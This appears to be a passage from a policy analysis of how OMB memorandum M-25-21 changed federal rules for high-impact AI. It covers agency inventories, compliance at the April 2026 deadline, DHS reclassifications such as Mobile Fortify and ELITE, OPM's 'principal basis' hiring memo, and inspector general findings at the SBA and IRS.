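This wording largely defeats the purpose of a presumption. Under M-24-10, a program that highlights evidence in disability files could fall within a listed purpose because it significantly influences examiners, and the CAIO then had to show why the practices should not apply to it. Under M-25-21, an agency can argue that the program falls outside the list because it is not a principal basis for the decision.

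Another part of M-25-21 supports a stricter reading. It describes the listed categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and requires agencies to document in writing any finding that a use in one of them does not meet the definition. If the categories covered only uses whose output was already a principal basis for a decision, agencies would have few such findings to document. M-25-21 does not resolve the inconsistency.

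The list itself is shorter, with 15 entries in place of two lists of 14. Most of the reduction comes from merging and rewording. Facial recognition by police, immigration risk assessments, medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits all remain. Among the purposes no longer listed are:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure
- detecting emotions or deception
- detecting student cheating
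- screening tenants, except where it concerns access to public housing.

A use that is no longer listed can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, and it may fall under another entry. For instance, using emotion detection to assess asylum seekers would still fall under the immigration entry. But when no entry applies, the agency does not have to document why it treats the use as low-risk.

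For uses that remain on the list, agencies can make a determination with less work and less scrutiny. The CAIO no longer has to make it personally, support it with a risk assessment or recertify it every year. "An appropriate agency official" makes it and notifies the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can overrule the official at any time, and agencies must still publish a summary of each determination with its justification. OMB receives the determination only if it asks. M-25-21's closing table of actions lists determinations among the items agencies must report directly to OMB, but the section it cites for this covers only waivers.

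### Pilots and waivers

M-25-21 exempts pilot programs from the practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the CAIO must certify it and keep a central record. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the practices to the pilot where practicable.

Under M-25-21, the agency could try the claims tool on live applications at one office before completing an impact assessment. M-24-10 had no such exemption for AI that affected real cases. A live trial could give better evidence than a test on old files, because examiners behave differently when their decisions count. But a pilot could turn into ordinary use, since M-25-21 doesn't limit how long it lasts or how many people it includes.

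The rules on waivers barely changed. Both memoranda set out the test for a waiver in the same words, including "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, is therefore mistaken in describing M-25-21's test as broader and more permissive than its predecessor. The CAIO must still decide on each waiver personally, report it to OMB and recertify it.

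### The administration's reasons and the objections

In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House presented M-25-21 as a break with the "risk-averse approach of the previous administration", promised to remove unnecessary restrictions, and redefined CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates". In a White House (2025) press release, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI.

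The inventories give this argument limited support. The number of reported uses rose from 710 in the 2023 inventory to 1,757 in December 2024, more than eight months after M-24-10 took effect. Some of the increase reflects fuller reporting, as the jump at the Justice Department suggests. Only about one in six uses in the updated inventory was rights- or safety-impacting, so the practices did not apply to most federal AI. The figures cannot show how many projects agencies abandoned or delayed because of the paperwork.

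The White House also promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT instead of creating new layers of approval. Young had already told agencies to enforce the practices, wherever possible, through existing mechanisms such as the authority to operate, so this was less of a change than it sounded.

Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that M-25-21 and a companion memorandum on buying AI largely reaffirmed the earlier strategy. The ACLU welcomed the continued requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, but objected to the loss of notice about adverse decisions. Wildgen's *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, written for the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, was more critical.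 It argued that omitting explicit language on civil rights and transparency would let in faulty and harmful AI.

The comparison supports parts of both views. The two memoranda are most alike in what they require an agency to do internally before it deploys a system. M-25-21 removed mainly protections that let people outside the agency learn about the AI, avoid it or find out whether it treats their group worse.

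Langevin was more concerned about the discretion that M-25-21 leaves to agencies. She argued that well-funded agencies could build sound procedures of their own, but smaller ones might struggle, including some whose tools most affect people with low incomes. M-24-10 had not solved this problem either, since VA, one of the largest departments, needed most of the extensions. But its fixed minimums, such as a yearly review, gave outsiders a common standard for judging every agency.

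Other critics doubted that the administration would follow its own rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the guidance was "encouraging" but that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, might ignore it. Wildgen cited reports that DOGE was using AI to choose which public servants to cut. M-25-21 lists firing federal employees among the purposes presumed to be high-impact, so the minimum practices would apply if the AI's output was a principal basis for those decisions. Civil rights advocates made a similar complaint about privacy in Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025), even though M-25-21 treats AI in immigration and asylum decisions as high-impact. Like M-24-10, M-25-21 sets no fixed penalty for agencies that fail to comply.

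## How agencies applied the practices to high-impact AI in 2025 and 2026

### The 2025 inventories

Fifty-six agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their first inventories under M-25-21 (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026) and classified about 12% of them as high-impact (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The total is about 70% higher than OMB's updated 2024 count of 2,133. GovExec reports 105% growth because it compares the total with OMB's interim 2024 count of 1,757.

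The 12% of uses classified as high-impact amount to roughly 430, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses a year earlier. The number of uses subject to the practices grew by about a quarter, much more slowly than the total. NASA accounts for some of the difference. Its count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects, and it classified only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share would have been closer to 14%, still below the 16% of 2024.

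VA classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. That is about half of the government's total. The share was 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but below 1% at Health and Human Services, as reported in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*

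Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, more than any other agency, but only two as high-impact. Neither was among the four uses it had classified as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. One of those four is a system from the software company Palantir that helps the department's refugee office process information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department decided the system was not high-impact because it only extracts data from scanned notices.

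Another of the four tools handled reports about the safety of children released from the refugee office's care. In the 2024 entry, the department said the AI would recommend which reports to prioritize. In a very similar entry for 2025, it mentioned only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, the lower classification is reasonable. But the department may have left the ranking out of the description, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions.

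Agencies across the government reported 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. The classification also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial software on a form instead of describing each one, but required them to list every high-impact use individually.

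### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had little time between publishing their inventories and the 3 April 2026 compliance deadline. The administration had moved the publication date from 2 December to 28 January, citing a 43-day government shutdown. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table sorts the responses and inventory changes described in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

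| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that all deployed high-impact uses complied | Veterans Affairs, Labor |
| Published inventories that still showed gaps | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy, EPA |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
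| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Gave no answer and posted no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, DHS |

VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the practices. In December 2024, by contrast, VA needed most of the government's extensions. However, Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA's 2025 entries gave less detail about risk management than the previous year's.

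The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the minimum practices. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

NASA also told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring procedures were unfinished and the independent review was not complete. Without a waiver, an agency has to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process, but M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", so it is less clear whether the department fell short. The EPA had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements.

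The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA removed it from a records management system. These changes may have corrected earlier mistakes, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone. They also meant the agencies no longer had to apply the practices to these systems, just as the deadline for doing so arrived. The Energy Department did not respond to a request for comment.

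The Department of Energy also recorded one of the few waivers in any inventory. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the tool did not need one because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. But agencies have little reason to use waivers if they can reclassify a tool with less scrutiny.

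The lack of updates from five departments mattered most at Justice and DHS, which had many high-impact uses. Health and Human Services had listed both of its high-impact uses as pre-deployment, and Commerce had left the high-impact category out of its inventory. DHS published its update in July 2026, more than three months late.

### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

In its January inventory, DHS listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 are about two fifths of all such determinations in the government.

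Mobile Fortify was among the uses that DHS did classify as high-impact. Immigration agents use this mobile app in the field to identify people. An agent photographs someone, and the app compares the person's face or fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using it in May 2025, a month after Vought issued M-25-21.

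Eight months later, ICE had not finished the AI impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It was still developing procedures to detect security problems and violations of privacy or civil liberties. It had no suitable fail-safe and no process for people to contest a result. The lack of an appeal process is serious because a false match could lead agents to detain the wrong person. ICE had until April to close these gaps.

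DHS had posted no update by the time of FedScoop's April survey. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this excuse because DHS had known about the deadline for a year. In July, the department filled in most of the missing risk management information for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). That article does not discuss Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE completed the assessment or set up an appeal process.

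The July update did show how DHS had handled several other systems:

- ICE moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage and deleted its risk management entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.
- CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the risk management information it had previously published.
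- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been in operation since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as pre-deployment.
- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending.
- The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but it marked the appeal process as not applicable.

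The license plate reader shows the weakness of the exemption for pilots, which are supposed to be limited in scale and duration. The reader has been operational for most of a year, so it does not look like a pilot, and DHS did not explain the change.

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January, April or July, so its public account in these reports consists mainly of the short justifications in the inventory. One covers ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact but decided that it was not, because its output is limited to standardized address data and is not a principal basis for significant decisions. An address could still affect where agents go and whom they encounter, even though it does not justify an arrest on its own.

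Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards. The CBP entry supports this criticism because it lacks the required justification. DHS did publish a justification for ELITE, and the dispute there is over whether DHS read "principal basis" correctly.

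### The dispute over "principal basis"

M-25-21 partly supports a narrow reading of "high-impact". Under a footnote, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies had used this argument to explain their determinations. She considered the definition "extremely narrow".

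The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, defended such a reading in August 2026. In a blog post titled *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it described other agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. It noted that federal hiring took 87 days on average. The government's target is 80.

OPM's director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argued that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. In that case, the official's own review justifies the decision. The memo applies this test to common hiring tasks:

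| Task for the AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official independently reviews and revises the draft | The official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review |
| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials in practice approve the output without checking the record |
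| Recommending which applicants to reject | An official verifies the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion | The official merely restates the AI's reasons |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | No official can trace or review how the AI produced the score |

Kupor's argument is formally consistent with M-25-21's rule that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, because his memo requires more than the presence of a reviewer. He would still classify a tool as high-impact if officials routinely approved whatever the AI produced.

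The argument is less convincing for real decisions, which can have more than one principal basis. An official might reject an applicant partly because of the application and partly because the AI's summary highlighted a missing qualification. Kupor tends to treat these as alternatives, with the official's review replacing the AI as the basis. But an official who reads the summary first may interpret everything else in light of it, then justify the decision entirely from the application.

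Independent review also saves less time if an official reads every application in full, but if the official skims them and relies on the AI's summaries, the tool may become high-impact without anyone changing its classification. Kupor partly addresses this by requiring sampling and quality checks for résumé screening, and by advising agencies to revisit a determination if audits show that the review is not working. Those checks will be essential, because a tool outside the high-impact category does not have to go through M-25-21's testing and monitoring.

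Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to its treatment of applicant evaluations. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he argued that a tool that summarizes candidates and makes recommendations will probably have a large effect on who gets the job. Under OPM's interpretation, an agency could use such a tool without applying the minimum practices. Like Kupor, he also noted that a high-impact label does not prohibit the use of a tool. The main burden the label adds is the work of applying the safeguards.

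Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. As she argues, this is easier to determine, but her test could cover a program that only sorts applications by date. M-24-10's presumption, with its test of significant influence, was a compromise between the two approaches.

Kupor developed the memo in consultation with OMB, but it presents OPM's views rather than official OMB determinations, and agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. Under its terms, M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict, so M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026.

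### What the inspectors general found

Two watchdog reports published on 28 September 2026 examined how agencies were applying M-25-21. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The SBA had also omitted from its inventory a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. It had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general considered the program high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Their view might be defensible if investigators examine each flagged loan independently, but the public can't assess that argument without an inventory entry.

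The omission was part of a longer record of poor reporting. GAO found that the SBA published no AI inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses. Before the April deadline, it reported that it had no high-impact AI, which is easy for an agency to report if it has not looked systematically. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

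The other report concerned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 61 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop. IRS policy provides for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and allows the agency to override a determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the agency's practice was less rigorous than its policy. Of five use cases, only one had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

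IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the checks. They may well have checked the data, but without records, neither an independent reviewer nor the official who accepts the risk can tell how thorough the checks were.

The IRS agreed to follow OMB's requirements and said that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. The April deadline had applied to those systems, and M-25-21 required the agency to stop using any that still lacked an assessment unless it had obtained a waiver. Almost six months after that deadline, the IRS described them as "currently deployed."
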